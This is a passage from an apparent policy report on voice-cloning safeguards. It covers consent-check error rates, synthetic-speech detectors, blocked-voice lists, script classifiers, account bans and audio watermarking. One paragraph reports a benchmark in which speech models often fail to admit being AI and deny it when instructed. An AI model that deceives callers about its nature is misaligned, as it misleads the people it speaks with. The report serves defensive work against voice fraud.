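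Published error rates for consent checks mostly don't account for synthetic voices. Saygili and colleagues tested their check only on human voices, from 13 consenting speakers, and report that it rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of readings by the wrong person. The false acceptance rate corresponds to about 11 of 2,460 pairs of recordings. The false rejection rate can't be a simple count, because 0.5% of the 84 genuine pairs is less than half a pair. Even if the check had rejected none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% or 4%.

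Researchers have studied synthetic speech mainly through ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that began in 2015. Entrants build software to tell real speech from fake, and the organisers test it on recordings the entrants haven't seen. A related challenge in 2022 tested speaker verification itself. A conventional system had an equal error rate of 23.83% when impostor attempts included both synthetic speech and other people's real voices. The best entry, which also looked for signs of synthesis, reduced this to 0.13%.

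That second number is too optimistic for a vendor in 2026, because the synthetic speech in the test dated from 2019. In ASVspoof 5, held in 2024 with newer generators, the best detector had an equal error rate of nearly 3% when entrants could train on outside data, and nearly 9% when they could use only the organisers' recordings. Detectors tend to do even worse on generators built after the detector was trained. These results support adding a detector and testing it again whenever cloning models improve, but a vendor can't infer its own error rate from them.

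OriginStory's *Authenticating the human origin of voice at the time of recording*, published by the FTC, proposes confirming at the moment of recording that a human is speaking and embedding the result in the audio. A vendor wouldn't have to guess afterwards whether the voice was human, but the speaker would need a device that supports the method. Ping Identity, which sells identity checks to businesses, scheduled the removal of its voice verification feature for 25 November 2026. Its *Create Custom Voice Phrase Content (deprecated)* gives no reason. Cloned speech is an obvious possible reason, though low demand would also explain the removal.

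### Which error rate matters most

An invented example shows how the errors combine. Suppose a vendor receives 10,000 requests, and the speaker has consented in 9,900 of them. Of the rest, 40 use a different person's voice for the check and 60 use a synthetic recording. The check wrongly refuses 2% of consenting speakers, accepts 5% of other people's voices and accepts 50% of synthetic recordings.

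The vendor then refuses 198 honest speakers (2% of 9,900). It also makes 32 unauthorised clones, 2 from wrong voices (5% of 40) and 30 from synthetic recordings (50% of 60). The table shows what happens when the vendor changes one thing at a time.

| Version of the check | Honest speakers refused | Unauthorised clones made |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 198 | 32 |
| Accepts no wrong voices at all | 198 | 30 |
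| Adds a detector that stops 80% of the synthetic recordings still getting through, and 1% of the honest speakers | 295 | 8 |
| Gives everyone a second attempt | 4 | 49 |

The number of unauthorised clones depends far more on how often the check accepts synthetic speech than on anything else. Distinguishing perfectly between human voices would prevent only two more clones, and a threshold strict enough to come close would refuse more honest speakers. The detector prevents 24 clones but refuses 97 more honest speakers, or about four for each clone prevented. This seems worthwhile if those people can get help from a human reviewer.

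Allowing retries gives synthetic recordings more chances to pass. If each attempt were independent, as the last row assumes, five attempts would let through 58 of the 60 synthetic recordings. The true number would probably be lower, because real attempts by the same person resemble each other. Still, a vendor that allows retries should count errors over the whole series rather than per attempt. It could allow several retries after a misread phrase but only one after a speaker mismatch.

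The example depends heavily on the split between wrong voices and synthetic recordings, which no vendor in the table has published. Refusals also need polite wording, because 198 of the 266 people refused in the original version of the check are honest.

### Confirming with an identified speaker

Even a flawless version of this check would establish only that someone whose voice resembles the sample had just said the right words. The vendor would still rely on the customer for that person's name. ElevenLabs admits that verification shows only that the requester was present and taking part. The words also don't specify which uses the speaker agreed to. A narrator who agreed to one audiobook may have read the same sentences as one who agreed to unlimited advertising.

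The vendor can contact the speaker directly to ask for consent. The message would name the customer, the intended uses and an end date, and the speaker would approve or decline. This works only if the vendor has some independent reason to believe that the address belongs to the speaker, because a customer who supplies the address may also be the one who answers.

ElevenLabs comes closest to this with professional clones. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*, customers can't clone another person's voice this way, even with that person's consent. The speaker has to make and verify the clone on their own account, then share it through a private link. This gives ElevenLabs a direct relationship with the speaker, but how much that proves about the speaker's identity depends on how well ElevenLabs vetted the account. The speaker also needs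 a paid plan, which is a lot to ask of someone recording a single advertisement.

Confirmation takes hours or days, so it makes little sense for a hobbyist who clones their own voice. A vendor could reserve it for customers who upload other people's voices, since the speaker may not want what the customer wants.

### People who can't complete the check

A consent challenge requires the speaker to talk, which excludes some of the people who most need a clone. Someone with advanced ALS may have only old home videos as a sample. Descript refuses to clone anyone who can't record its statement. A person who can still talk may sound so different from the old recordings that speaker verification rejects them, and ElevenLabs' advice to imitate the style of the sample won't help. If a person communicates through a speech device, a detector will correctly classify the voice as synthetic and reject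 it.

A person needs to review these cases. Customers who can't pass Voice CAPTCHA can send documents to ElevenLabs, according to its *Request PVC manual verification*. Patients and clinicians can also apply directly to the company's programme for people with permanent speech loss, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises technology companies' blog posts. A speech therapist can confirm who the patient is and watch them agree by typing or using an eye-tracking device. Verification would be easier if people who bank their voices completed a consent challenge while they could still speak, and stored the result with the recordings.

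Less severe difficulties probably affect more people. Ten seconds may be too short for someone with dyslexia or a stammer, and a blind person can't read a prompt from the screen. The vendor could play the phrase aloud and give the speaker more time to repeat it.

The dead can't give new consent, and Descript won't clone their voices. A vendor that does would have to choose between consent the person gave while alive and permission from whoever controls their estate. Consent from the person is preferable if it mentions use after death, which a general consent statement doesn't. The estate's permission can satisfy the law without showing what the person wanted. Since 2025, California has required this permission for digital replicas of dead performers in many films and recordings. To verify an estate's claim, a vendor has to check documents and can't rely on software.

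Children raise the opposite problem, because a ten-year-old can read a phrase and pass every technical check but can't legally consent. SpeechGen's *Voice Cloning Service Terms of Use* bar anyone under 18 from making a clone, even with a parent's permission. This rule is simple to apply and avoids the question of whether a parent is acting in the child's interest, but it also excludes children who are losing their speech, leaving them with a stock voice. A vendor willing to make exceptions could require the parent's identity document, the child's own reading and a clinician's letter. It could also ask the child again at 18, by which time their voice will have changed.

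### Actors, agents and remote clients

Performers often leave contracts to an agent, who can negotiate the terms but can't pass a consent challenge for them, because the performer has to read the phrase into a microphone. Speechify explicitly rejects permission relayed by someone else. This protects performers, because an agent or producer might have misunderstood what the performer agreed to, or might not have asked.

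Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* and found that very few had an agent. One who did said they signed contracts after little more than a glance. When the agent asked a television client to confirm that it wouldn't use the recordings for AI, the client refused, and they turned the job down. Actors without agents have to ask such questions themselves, often of anonymous clients on casting websites.

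The actors considered auditions especially risky because they send clients clean recordings before anyone has signed a contract. One recalled a client who used an audition recording for the finished job, though the client later booked the actor. A consent challenge would stop a client from making a clone with only an old audition recording. It would be less effective if the client slipped the consent phrase into the audition script, so the phrase should mention cloning in words that no actor could mistake for part of an advertisement.

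Consent can also be hard to verify when the speaker is remote. In an undated post on Descript's feedback board, *Remote Overdubbing*, a customer described two clients who recorded their scripts and consent at home and sent in the files. The clones failed every time. The team eventually gave each client temporary access to its Descript account and taught them to record there, which was hard for the less technical ones. A single-use link that opens only the consent page would let a remote speaker give consent without seeing the rest of the account.

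### Withdrawing consent

Few vendors say much about what happens to a clone when the speaker withdraws consent or the contract ends. Under Speechify's rules, the clone belongs to the customer's workspace, and only members with the right permissions can delete it. A speaker outside the workspace would have to ask the customer to delete it or persuade Speechify to step in. Speakers hold ElevenLabs' professional clones in their own accounts, which should make the clones easier to take back.

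Workflow Corporation's *Voice Cloning and Biometric Data Notice* (2026), for its cloning product Voice Buddy, is addressed partly to people who have just learned that somebody else uploaded their voice, and explains how to have it erased. This is sensible, because the person with the strongest reason to want a clone deleted may never have been a customer and so may have no account to log into. The vendor will need to check that the request is genuine, and could do so with another consent challenge. If the reading matches the clone's sample, the vendor can suspend the clone at once and settle any contract dispute afterwards. The match threshold can be lower than for making a clone, because a false match would only interrupt somebody's work for a day or two.

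To remove an instant clone, the vendor must delete the sample and any embedding computed from it. For a professional clone, it must also delete the trained part of the model. PatientDesk AI, for instance, deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, but the clone keeps working. A vendor cannot delete audio that the customer has already downloaded.

The consent recording is harder to deal with because it is both a sample of the person's voice and the vendor's evidence that the clone was legitimate while it existed. Someone who wants their voice erased will want the recording deleted too, but either side may need it in a dispute. The vendor could keep it offline for a fixed period, where the cloning system can't access it, and then delete it. The revised NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2026 to protect people from digital replicas made without their consent,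 would give vendors another reason to keep such evidence if it became law.

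## Blocking protected voices, screening scripts and removing abusers

A synthetic recording may pass a consent check, and some instant clones are made without one. Vendors also have controls that don't require the speaker to take part. They can refuse to clone particular voices, screen customers' scripts, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

### How a blocked-voice list works

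A blocked-voice list is a set of voices that a vendor's system refuses to clone. The vendor collects recordings of each protected person and stores an embedding of the voice, as in speaker verification. When a customer uploads a sample, the system compares it with every entry and refuses to make the clone if any similarity score is above a set threshold. ElevenLabs screens uploaded samples against a list it calls No Go Voices, but it does not disclose its method, so the details may differ from those described here.

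Long lists produce more false matches, so the threshold has to be stricter than for a consent check. Even at a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a list of 1,000 voices will wrongly block about one in 1,000 innocent customers. A stricter threshold also misses more protected voices, especially in noisy or old recordings. Storing several recordings of each person, made in different settings, should help.

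ElevenLabs introduced the safeguard before the 2024 elections. An early help page covered only political figures, including those active in the US and UK campaigns. By autumn 2024 the list had grown to hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). The company now also includes "other widely recognized figures" but gives no current total. It adds names as new election cycles begin and in response to current events, user reports, outside intelligence and its own monitoring.

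Any list of protected voices lags behind events. A candidate who unexpectedly wins a primary immediately becomes worth impersonating, and the school principal whose voice the athletic director cloned would probably never have been on the list. If the vendor keeps the names secret, abusers can't simply look up who is unprotected, but a town councillor can't find out whether she is covered either. The vendor could tell her privately after confirming her identity.

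### Soundalikes, impressions and parody

Some customers naturally sound like someone famous, and the software can mistake one voice for the other. A vendor can let a customer who fails the check complete a consent challenge and then have a person review the case. The reviewer should hear the customer talk normally, because a good impressionist could read the consent phrase in character. It is harder to decide whether to clone an impression at all. The performance belongs to the impressionist, but a clone of an impression of a politician could deceive voters almost as well as a clone of the politician's own voice.

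Parody is difficult for a blocked-voice list because the system decides before there is a script. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* considers whether material is parody or satire and whether it features public officials or well-known people, which is possible because YouTube has the finished video. A voice match produces the same result whether a comedian or a fraudster uploads the speech. In 2024 ElevenLabs prohibited all mimicry of candidates and elected officials. In its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, ElevenLabs promises to consider the purpose and circumstances of content when reviewing possible violations, but that may not help a comedian whose upload the system has already refused.

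Protected people sometimes need an exception too, so that they can clone their own voices. ElevenLabs says it has helped lawmakers "reclaim their voices", and any lawmaker on the blocklist would have needed one. The vendor should limit the exception to a single account and keep blocking the voice everywhere else.

### Why the list can't cover private people

Blocking a list of public figures' voices would not prevent most family-emergency fraud, because the cloned voice usually belongs to someone no vendor has heard of. The Joint Economic Committee letters mention Merrimack County, New Hampshire, where police investigated dozens of scam calls in 2024. The callers allegedly used AI to sound like relatives or police officers. They deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000.

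To extend the list to everyone, a vendor would have to collect voice recordings from millions of people who have never used its service, and criminals would want to steal the recordings. False matches would also overwhelm the system. At the same one in a million error rate, each innocent sample would produce an average of one false match against a list of a million people. Honest customers would be on the list themselves, so the vendor would have to ask each of them to prove that the voice was theirs, which is a consent check that doesn't need a list.

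Voluntary registers avoid some of these problems, but the existing ones mostly serve people who work with their voices. Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching to its system for detecting deepfakes of creators in September 2026. The Japanese non-profit AILAS issues IDs for voices that actors have authorised for AI use, and ElevenLabs (2025) agreed to display them in its voice library. More than 3,700 professionals were eligible, and the partners expected up to 20%, or about 740 people, to join in the first year. An AILAS ID shows customers that a voice is authorised, but it doesn't block clones of anyone else.

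Few private people would register their voices before anything had happened to them. A vendor could more usefully offer to add someone's voice to its list after they report an unauthorised clone. This would be too late for the first victim, but it would make it harder for the same fraudster to clone that voice again from a new account.

### Screening the words

Many scams, like swatting calls, work with any convincing voice, so the vendor also has to check what the customer wants the voice to say. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, 2026) tested six voice models on 4,100 people, and in the most successful condition 36% would or might have fallen for the scam. The caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else, whether or not people thought the caller was an AI.

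The simplest filter is a list of phrases common in scams or abuse. It is fast and costs little to run, and the vendor can easily explain a refusal. But it misses paraphrases, and it may block a bank's warning that quotes a scam. A classifier is a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable scripts, and it can recognise wording that wasn't in its training examples. It scores each new script, and the vendor chooses the threshold for blocking. Human reviewers can consider the context, but they are slow and have to read customers' private words.

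A vendor can screen a script before generating the audio or afterwards. Screening beforehand can prevent the harm, but the filter has to be quick because the customer is waiting. Later screening can't recall the clip, but it leaves time for human judgment, slower software and comparisons between clips. ElevenLabs does both. Its automated systems look for material such as child sexual exploitation, hate speech and fraud, and can block some of it before generation. They may also classify finished content to help reviewers. In 2024 the company had a separate classifier for political content.

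Human review doesn't always correct the software's mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025) quotes an MIT Technology Review article about Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neuron disease who speaks through an ElevenLabs clone of her old voice. She typed a cheerful message containing "arse" and "knickers". The next day she received a warning about inappropriate language, and then, by her account, "a human banned me". ElevenLabs apologised and reinstated her, but the reason for the ban remained unclear. Because a ban takes away the voice of a user like Esser, vendors should flag such accounts and require a senior reviewer to approve any suspension.

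Fraud is harder to spot than swearing because the words are often harmless. "Mum, I've had an accident and I need your help" could come from a radio play, a road safety campaign or a person who types to speak. A call from someone posing as a bank can use nearly the same script as a real one. Whether a call is fraudulent depends on who is calling whom and whether the story is true, which a classifier can't tell from the text. In a live conversation, software may send one sentence at a time, so the classifier might receive only "Yes, I'm still here."

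When an AI agent handles the call, the vendor can also screen the customer's instructions to the agent. *RealityTest*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how often models admit to being AI. When asked directly, speech models admitted it in 10% to 57% of responses. Adding a one-line instruction never to admit it reduced the rate to between 3% and 27% across all the text and speech models tested. A vendor could check for such instructions before the first call. Some would come from harmless role-play apps, so the vendor should ask what the agent is for before refusing.

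### What account behaviour adds

Account records supply some of the context that a single script lacks. A new customer might make 30 clones in a week, fail several consent checks, and then send the same plea for bail money 200 times with different names. Each script might pass, but the combination has few innocent explanations. A dental practice also sends hundreds of similar messages, but it uses one voice and the messages match the business it described at sign-up. A sudden change in how an old account is used is another warning sign, since the owner may have sold it or lost control of it.

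This kind of monitoring requires records, and some customers pay for the vendor not to keep them. For these customers, a vendor could keep only counts of clones and requests, along with codes that show when two scripts are nearly the same. ElevenLabs' policy also covers software that customers run offline or on their own premises, where the company may not see any scripts. Patterns of behaviour also take time to emerge, so the first few victims will probably have been called before the vendor notices anything.

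### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is probably a tiny share of what a large vendor generates, which limits what any filter can do. In an invented example, a vendor generates 1,000,000 clips, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the fraudulent clips and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent ones.

The filter flags 90 fraudulent clips and about 5,000 innocent ones (0.5% of 999,900), so only 1.8% of flagged clips are fraudulent. The table shows two ways to improve this. In the last row, the vendor acts only when the account has also behaved suspiciously, which is assumed to be true for 80% of the flagged fraudulent clips and 2% of the flagged innocent ones.

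| Version of the filter | Clips flagged | Fraudulent clips among them | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5,090 | 90 | 1.8% |
| False alarm rate reduced to 0.05% | 590 | 90 | 15% |
| Original filter plus suspicious account behaviour | 172 | 72 | 42% |

If the vendor automatically blocks everything the original filter flags, it stops 90 of the 100 fraudulent clips but also blocks one innocent clip in 200. That may be acceptable if the customer can reword the script or confirm their identity within a minute. It is much worse on a live call, where a blocked sentence means silence. Flags alone would be a very poor basis for closing accounts, because the filter flags about 56 innocent clips for every fraudulent one. Someone who speaks through a clone and generates 100 clips a day would set off a false alarm every other day on average.

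Human reviewers would need about 170 hours to check all 5,090 flagged clips at two minutes each, and many of the calls would be over by then. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly upheld just 2% of the false alarms, they would penalise 100 legitimate clips, more than the number of fraudulent clips they could catch.

A vendor can do better by matching its response to the evidence. For one flagged script, it might impose a short delay or request further verification. If the account also behaves suspiciously, the vendor can hold its clips automatically while a person reviews the whole account. In the example, that leaves 172 clips to review, which takes less than six hours. However, 18 of the fraudulent clips the filter caught would go out after at most a short delay.

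### Warnings, bans and reports to the police

ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* lists warnings, removal of the voice, an account ban and cooperation with the authorities as possible responses to misuse. In 2024 the company also put some users on probation. Where EU rules apply, it must give the reason for restricting an account and explain how to challenge the decision. Esser's case suggests that a customer banned without explanation has little to appeal against.

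ElevenLabs treats an attempt to break its rules as a violation even if the attempt fails. This lets it act against someone who keeps uploading politicians' voices before any upload gets through. However, the rule is risky for people who naturally sound like a protected person, because their honest uploads look like attempts. A vendor could reasonably ignore one match and investigate an account whose uploads match several different protected people.

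Companies often ban abusers after the damage is done. After the Biden robocalls had gone out, the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop concluded that the caller had used ElevenLabs' technology. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024) that ElevenLabs had traced the clip and suspended its creator's account. Suspension can still protect later targets if the person can't easily return. ElevenLabs said in 2024 that it used contact and payment details to block sign-ups linked to fraud or high-risk locations. Blocking by location also excludes honest people in those places.

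ElevenLabs may report users to the police where the law requires it or where it sees a serious risk of harm offline. This leaves the company considerable discretion, and Senator Hassan asked when it makes such reports. Investigators would need the account details, the scripts and the time each clip was generated, so the company should preserve these before deleting a banned account.

### Complaints from people who have been cloned

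ElevenLabs has a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent, and its general form for reporting illegal content does not require an account. The person complaining must first work out which vendor made the clone. That is hard after a phone call, because the family that received it usually has no recording to test.

Some complaints are about the vendor itself. Pappas (2024), in *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*, reported that two audiobook narrators had sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it cloned their voices without consent and let customers use the clones for free under the names "Bella" and "Adam". Screening customers' uploads can't resolve such complaints, so someone outside the product team should handle them.

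### Sharing warnings between vendors

A user banned by one vendor can sign up with another the same day. ElevenLabs has said it wants to extend its blocked-voice safeguards with industry partners, and it belongs to a California task force on technology-enabled fraud. In 2026 Senator Warner's office published a letter asking AI companies to share detection methods or classifiers with each other, content distributors and trusted news organisations. The letter also asked for rapid-response channels.

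Sharing a list of blocked voices is hard because embeddings from different speaker encoders aren't comparable. Vendors would have to agree on one encoder or exchange the recordings themselves. Exchanging recordings is easy for a president, whose speeches are public, but a private victim would need to give permission. Vendors could more easily share payment and device details as scrambled codes, but mistakes would also spread. If several vendors had copied Esser's ban, she would have had to appeal to each of them. It would be safer to share the reason for a warning and let each vendor decide for itself.

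### What vendors publish

Vendors describe their safeguards in much more detail than their results. Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how many attempts to clone blocked voices it had detected, and what share of those it had stopped in real time. The company's statement, quoted in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), mentioned "a comprehensive set of safeguards" but gave no figures. LOVO, Speechify and VEED, which received similar letters, did not immediately comment. None of the four appears to have published a full reply by early December 2026.

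The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle illegal content, requires the services it covers to publish moderation data at least once a year. The first reports in a standard format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page states that the company publishes such reports but contains no enforcement figures. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers action against accounts and refers readers to completed data templates.

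Even published numbers can be hard to interpret. Telnyx, which provides telephone and voice services, reported receiving no orders from EU authorities to remove illegal content or provide information, but it said this count excludes the police requests for subscriber details that it routinely receives under national laws. A large number of bans is also ambiguous, because it could reflect good detection, widespread abuse or many mistakes. Readers would learn more if vendors also reported how many bans they reversed on appeal and how many unauthorised clones they found only after someone had used them.

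A vendor can't calculate the success rate of its blocked-voice list from its own logs, because they don't record the clones it failed to recognise. To measure it, the vendor would need to regularly upload test samples of protected people's voices, or let outsiders do so. Outside testers have already cloned some voices that vendors meant to block.

ElevenLabs does give some outside researchers access. In February 2026 it agreed to a three-year partnership that lets the AI Security Institute use its models for large controlled studies. UK AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* includes mitigations in the scope, but its two specific questions are how well people can recognise an AI in live conversation and how their beliefs about the caller affect trust and behaviour. A June memorandum from the UK Government committed both sides to continuing and deepening the work. They don't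 appear to have published any results yet, and RealityTest comes from the same institute but is not presented as a product of the partnership. Answers to the two questions would help vendors decide when an agent should announce that it is an AI, but would not show how often ElevenLabs' filters miss a scam.

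## Watermarking generated speech and tracing it to an account

When a harmful clip gets past the filters, someone has to work out which vendor's software made it and which customer asked for it. A vendor can prepare for this by adding an inaudible watermark to all the speech it generates. The watermark's usefulness depends on how much damage it survives and how much information it carries.

### How a neural watermark works

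Most recent audio watermarks rely on two neural networks trained together. A generator adds a faint signal to the speech, and a detector checks recordings for that signal. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) describes a typical design. The software turns the speech into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. One network converts a message of 10 bits (ones and zeros) into a pattern and repeats it along the whole clip, so that even a short excerpt contains a copy. The generator blends the pattern into the spectrogram, and the software turns the result back into sound. The detector estimates the pattern at each moment of a recording, combines the estimates and outputs the message.

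The watermark has to survive whatever happens to the clip later, so the engineers simulate this during training. They damage the marked speech with noise, filters or compression before the detector receives it. If x is the original speech, m the message, G the generator, A the damage and D the detector, then the marked speech and the recovered message are

x′ = G(x, m) and m′ = D(A(x′))

Training adjusts both networks to reduce a combined error:

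error = λ₁ · difference(x, x′) + λ₂ · difference(m, m′)

The first term keeps the watermark quiet and the second keeps it readable. These goals conflict because a louder signal is easier to read, so engineers balance them by choosing the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Chernin and Fetaya weight message errors on damaged audio ten times as heavily as differences in the sound. The networks learn to put the signal where the simulated damage doesn't reach it, but the signal may not survive kinds of damage absent from training.

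CRAW marks finished audio, so a vendor can use it with any speech model. But marking is a separate step, which anyone running the model on their own computer could skip. *NeuMark-Native* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) builds the watermark into generation instead. Its speech model produces a sequence of audio codes, a watermark network alters them, and a decoder turns the altered codes into sound. With an earlier built-in system, engineers had to retrain the speech model from scratch whenever they changed the watermark. NeuMark-Native leaves the speech model unchanged, and training the watermark part took about 69 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. This matters because a vendor may have to replace a watermark quickly once people learn to remove it.

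### From "synthetic" to a customer's account

The simplest watermark shows only that a clip is synthetic. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) presents one. A website can use such a watermark to label artificial speech, but it can't identify a customer because every clip carries the same mark. To trace a clip to a customer, the watermark has to carry a message, such as a code for the account.

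Longer messages make mistaken identity less likely. Suppose each account has a random code of n bits, and the vendor accepts a match if at least k bits agree. The detector outputs n bits even when a recording has no watermark, and each of them agrees with a given code half the time by chance. The probability of a false match with one account is therefore the upper tail of a binomial distribution with p = 1/2:

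P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. With 32 bits and at least 28 required to agree, P is about 0.00001. A false match is therefore unlikely if the vendor checks only one account it already suspects. But if it searches a million account codes, it should expect about ten false matches for a recording it never generated.

The vendor could require all 32 bits to agree, which reduces the expected number of false matches to about 0.0002, but then a single damaged bit would prevent a match with the right account. Doubling the message to 64 bits and requiring 56 to agree gives a similar result (about 0.0003) and still tolerates the same share of errors, but a longer message is harder to hide in a short clip. The formula also assumes that the detector's output on unmarked speech is as random as coin flips. Real detectors may produce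 some values more often than others, so a vendor should measure false matches on a large set of genuine recordings.

Many recent watermarks carry only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. With a million accounts, about 15 would share each code. CRAW's 10 bits allow 1,024 values, or nearly 1,000 accounts per code. A short code can still narrow the search if the vendor keeps logs, because the vendor can check which of the accounts sharing that code generated the words in the clip.

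Damage to a clip usually makes the watermark's message unreadable before it makes the watermark undetectable. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) measured both effects with a 16-bit watermark. After moderate compression by a neural codec, a learned compressor that rebuilds audio from a compact code, the detector found the watermark in 92.5% of clips but recovered the whole message from only 37.0%. Stronger compression reduced these figures to 54.6% and 4.1%. In such cases, a vendor would often know that a clip came from its system but not who had made it.

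Researchers often report the share of individual bits they recover, which can make tracing look easier than it is. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 95.6% of the bits in a 32-bit message after one neural codec. If the errors were independent, only about 24% of clips would have all 32 bits right. Accepting up to four wrong bits would make nearly 99% of clips traceable, but it would also produce about ten false matches per million accounts.

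### What the mark survives

The best watermarks now largely survive ordinary processing. Chernin and Fetaya tested the CRAW watermark against 13 kinds of editing and filtering, including low-quality MP3 compression and cutting away 95% of the clip. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed marks and false alarms, was at least 0.975 in every test. Juvela tried six kinds of conventional compression on AudioSeal, an older watermark that many researchers use for comparison, and could still detect it in every clip.

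Much less is known about telephone calls, because none of these papers sent marked speech over a real telephone line. Chernin and Fetaya came closest by reducing the audio to 8,000 samples per second, the traditional telephone rate, and CRAW lost almost nothing. When Juvela filtered out all sound above 4 kHz, roughly as a traditional line does, AudioSeal was still detectable in every clip, but Juvela's own watermark was detectable in only 69.4%. Room echo reduced that watermark's detection rate to 25.4%, which would matter if a caller played a clip through a loudspeaker. A real call combines a narrow frequency range with speech compression, background noise and lost data, so separate tests probably understate the damage. A vendor can measure the combined effect fairly cheaply by playing marked clips over actual calls.

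Neural codecs are a harder problem because they save space by discarding details that listeners won't miss, and those details are a natural place to hide a watermark. Chernin and Fetaya tested five earlier watermarks on three neural codecs. The best score was 0.252, which corresponds to finding about 15% of marked clips at their false alarm rate of 1%. This damage can also be unintentional, since calling apps and speech models increasingly use these codecs.

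Some researchers have responded by including neural codecs in the simulated damage. Juvela trained seven versions of the same watermark and found that the choice of codec mattered a great deal. One version detected its mark in 99.7% of clips that had gone through its own training codec, but in only 21% of unaltered clips. The best version alternated between two codecs that compress speech very tightly. Other researchers put the watermark into the codes that a neural codec tries to preserve. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) does this for finished recordings, and NeuMark-Native extends the method to speech as a model generates it.

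| System | What the mark carries | Score after ordinary processing | Score after neural codecs | Sound quality | Where it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvela's two-codec version | Presence only | 69–98%, except echo | 63–98% | No clear difference in a listening test | Echo (25%) and repeated codec processing (22% at worst) |
| CRAW | 10 bits | 0.975–0.995 | 0.826–0.987 | 3.99 | Weakest on one codec absent from training |
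| NeuMark, more robust version | 16 bits | 0.98 on average | 0.88 on average | 2.32 | No better than guessing after extreme compression |
| NeuMark-Native | 16 bits | 91–96% on average | 49–61% on average | 4.21–4.32, compared with the same synthetic speech before marking | Misses about half the clips after neural codecs on one of two test sets |

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. Juvela's scores are the share of marked clips detected at a false alarm rate of 1%, while NeuMark-Native's use a much stricter rate of 0.1%. CRAW's are F1 scores. Guessing would give a NeuMark score of 0.5. The quality figures, apart from Juvela's, are PESQ scores, which are software estimates of how close speech sounds to a reference recording and have a maximum of roughly 4.6.

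### What robustness costs

CRAW shows most clearly how making a watermark more robust can worsen the sound. When Chernin and Fetaya trained an existing watermark to survive neural codecs and other realistic damage, its PESQ speech-quality score fell from 4.02 to 3.06. They recovered most of the loss by having the detector give more weight to the most informative moments and by removing the watermark from the tenth of the spectrogram where listeners would notice it most. Removing part of the watermark weakened it, so they also send each bit three times, which lets the detector correct some errors. Finding the sensitive parts of the spectrogram adds about 150 milliseconds per clip. That delay doesn't matter for an audiobook, but it is twice the computing time ElevenLabs quotes for its fastest speech model.

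NeuMark's low quality score comes mostly from the codec, which has to rebuild the recording before the watermark can go in. AudioSeal, which skips this step, scored 4.43 on the same test. A vendor whose speech model already ends in a codec would avoid most of this loss by building the mark in, and NeuMark-Native's results support this. However, Wu and colleagues tested NeuMark-Native on a speech model whose unmarked output was so unclear that transcription software got about 36% of the words wrong. A mark that is hard to notice in such speech could be easier to notice in a good commercial voice.

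Even a large loss of audio quality may not make a watermark robust in general. Hu and colleagues raised the share of watermark bits recovered after one codec from 78.8% to 97.1% by using that codec more in training, but the speech-quality score PESQ fell from 3.73 to 3.43. In a harsher version of the same test, all their systems still performed close to chance. Because new codecs appear quickly, a vendor should expect to keep testing and retraining its watermark.

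### Metadata, classifiers and logs

Signed metadata is an alternative that leaves the sound unchanged. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record to the file stating what software made it and when. The vendor signs the record cryptographically, so anyone can check who issued it and whether the file has changed since. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is lost if someone saves the sound in a format that doesn't keep it, and a telephone call transmits no file. C2PA's "soft binding" combines the two methods by using a watermark as a reference to a stored copy of the record, so that software can reattach the record after someone has stripped it out.

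A classifier looks for traces that a particular vendor's models leave in their output. It needs no watermark, so it also works on clips generated before the vendor began marking its output. When ElevenLabs launched its AI Speech Classifier in 2023, it reported accuracy of over 99% on unmodified audio and over 90% after a codec or echo, with further losses after more processing. New models can also leave different traces. An August 2025 copy of ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* page warned that the tool did not reliably classify audio from the newer v3 model.

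The company now reports that the classifier has 80% recall and 99% precision on unmodified files, meaning that it finds 80% of ElevenLabs clips and that 99% of its positive results are correct. Precision depends on the share of uploads that came from ElevenLabs. If the company's test set was half ElevenLabs audio, the figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 0.8% of other clips. About half the positive results would then be wrong if only 1% of uploads came from ElevenLabs. A court or newspaper should therefore not read "99% precision" as a 99% chance that a particular clip is fake.

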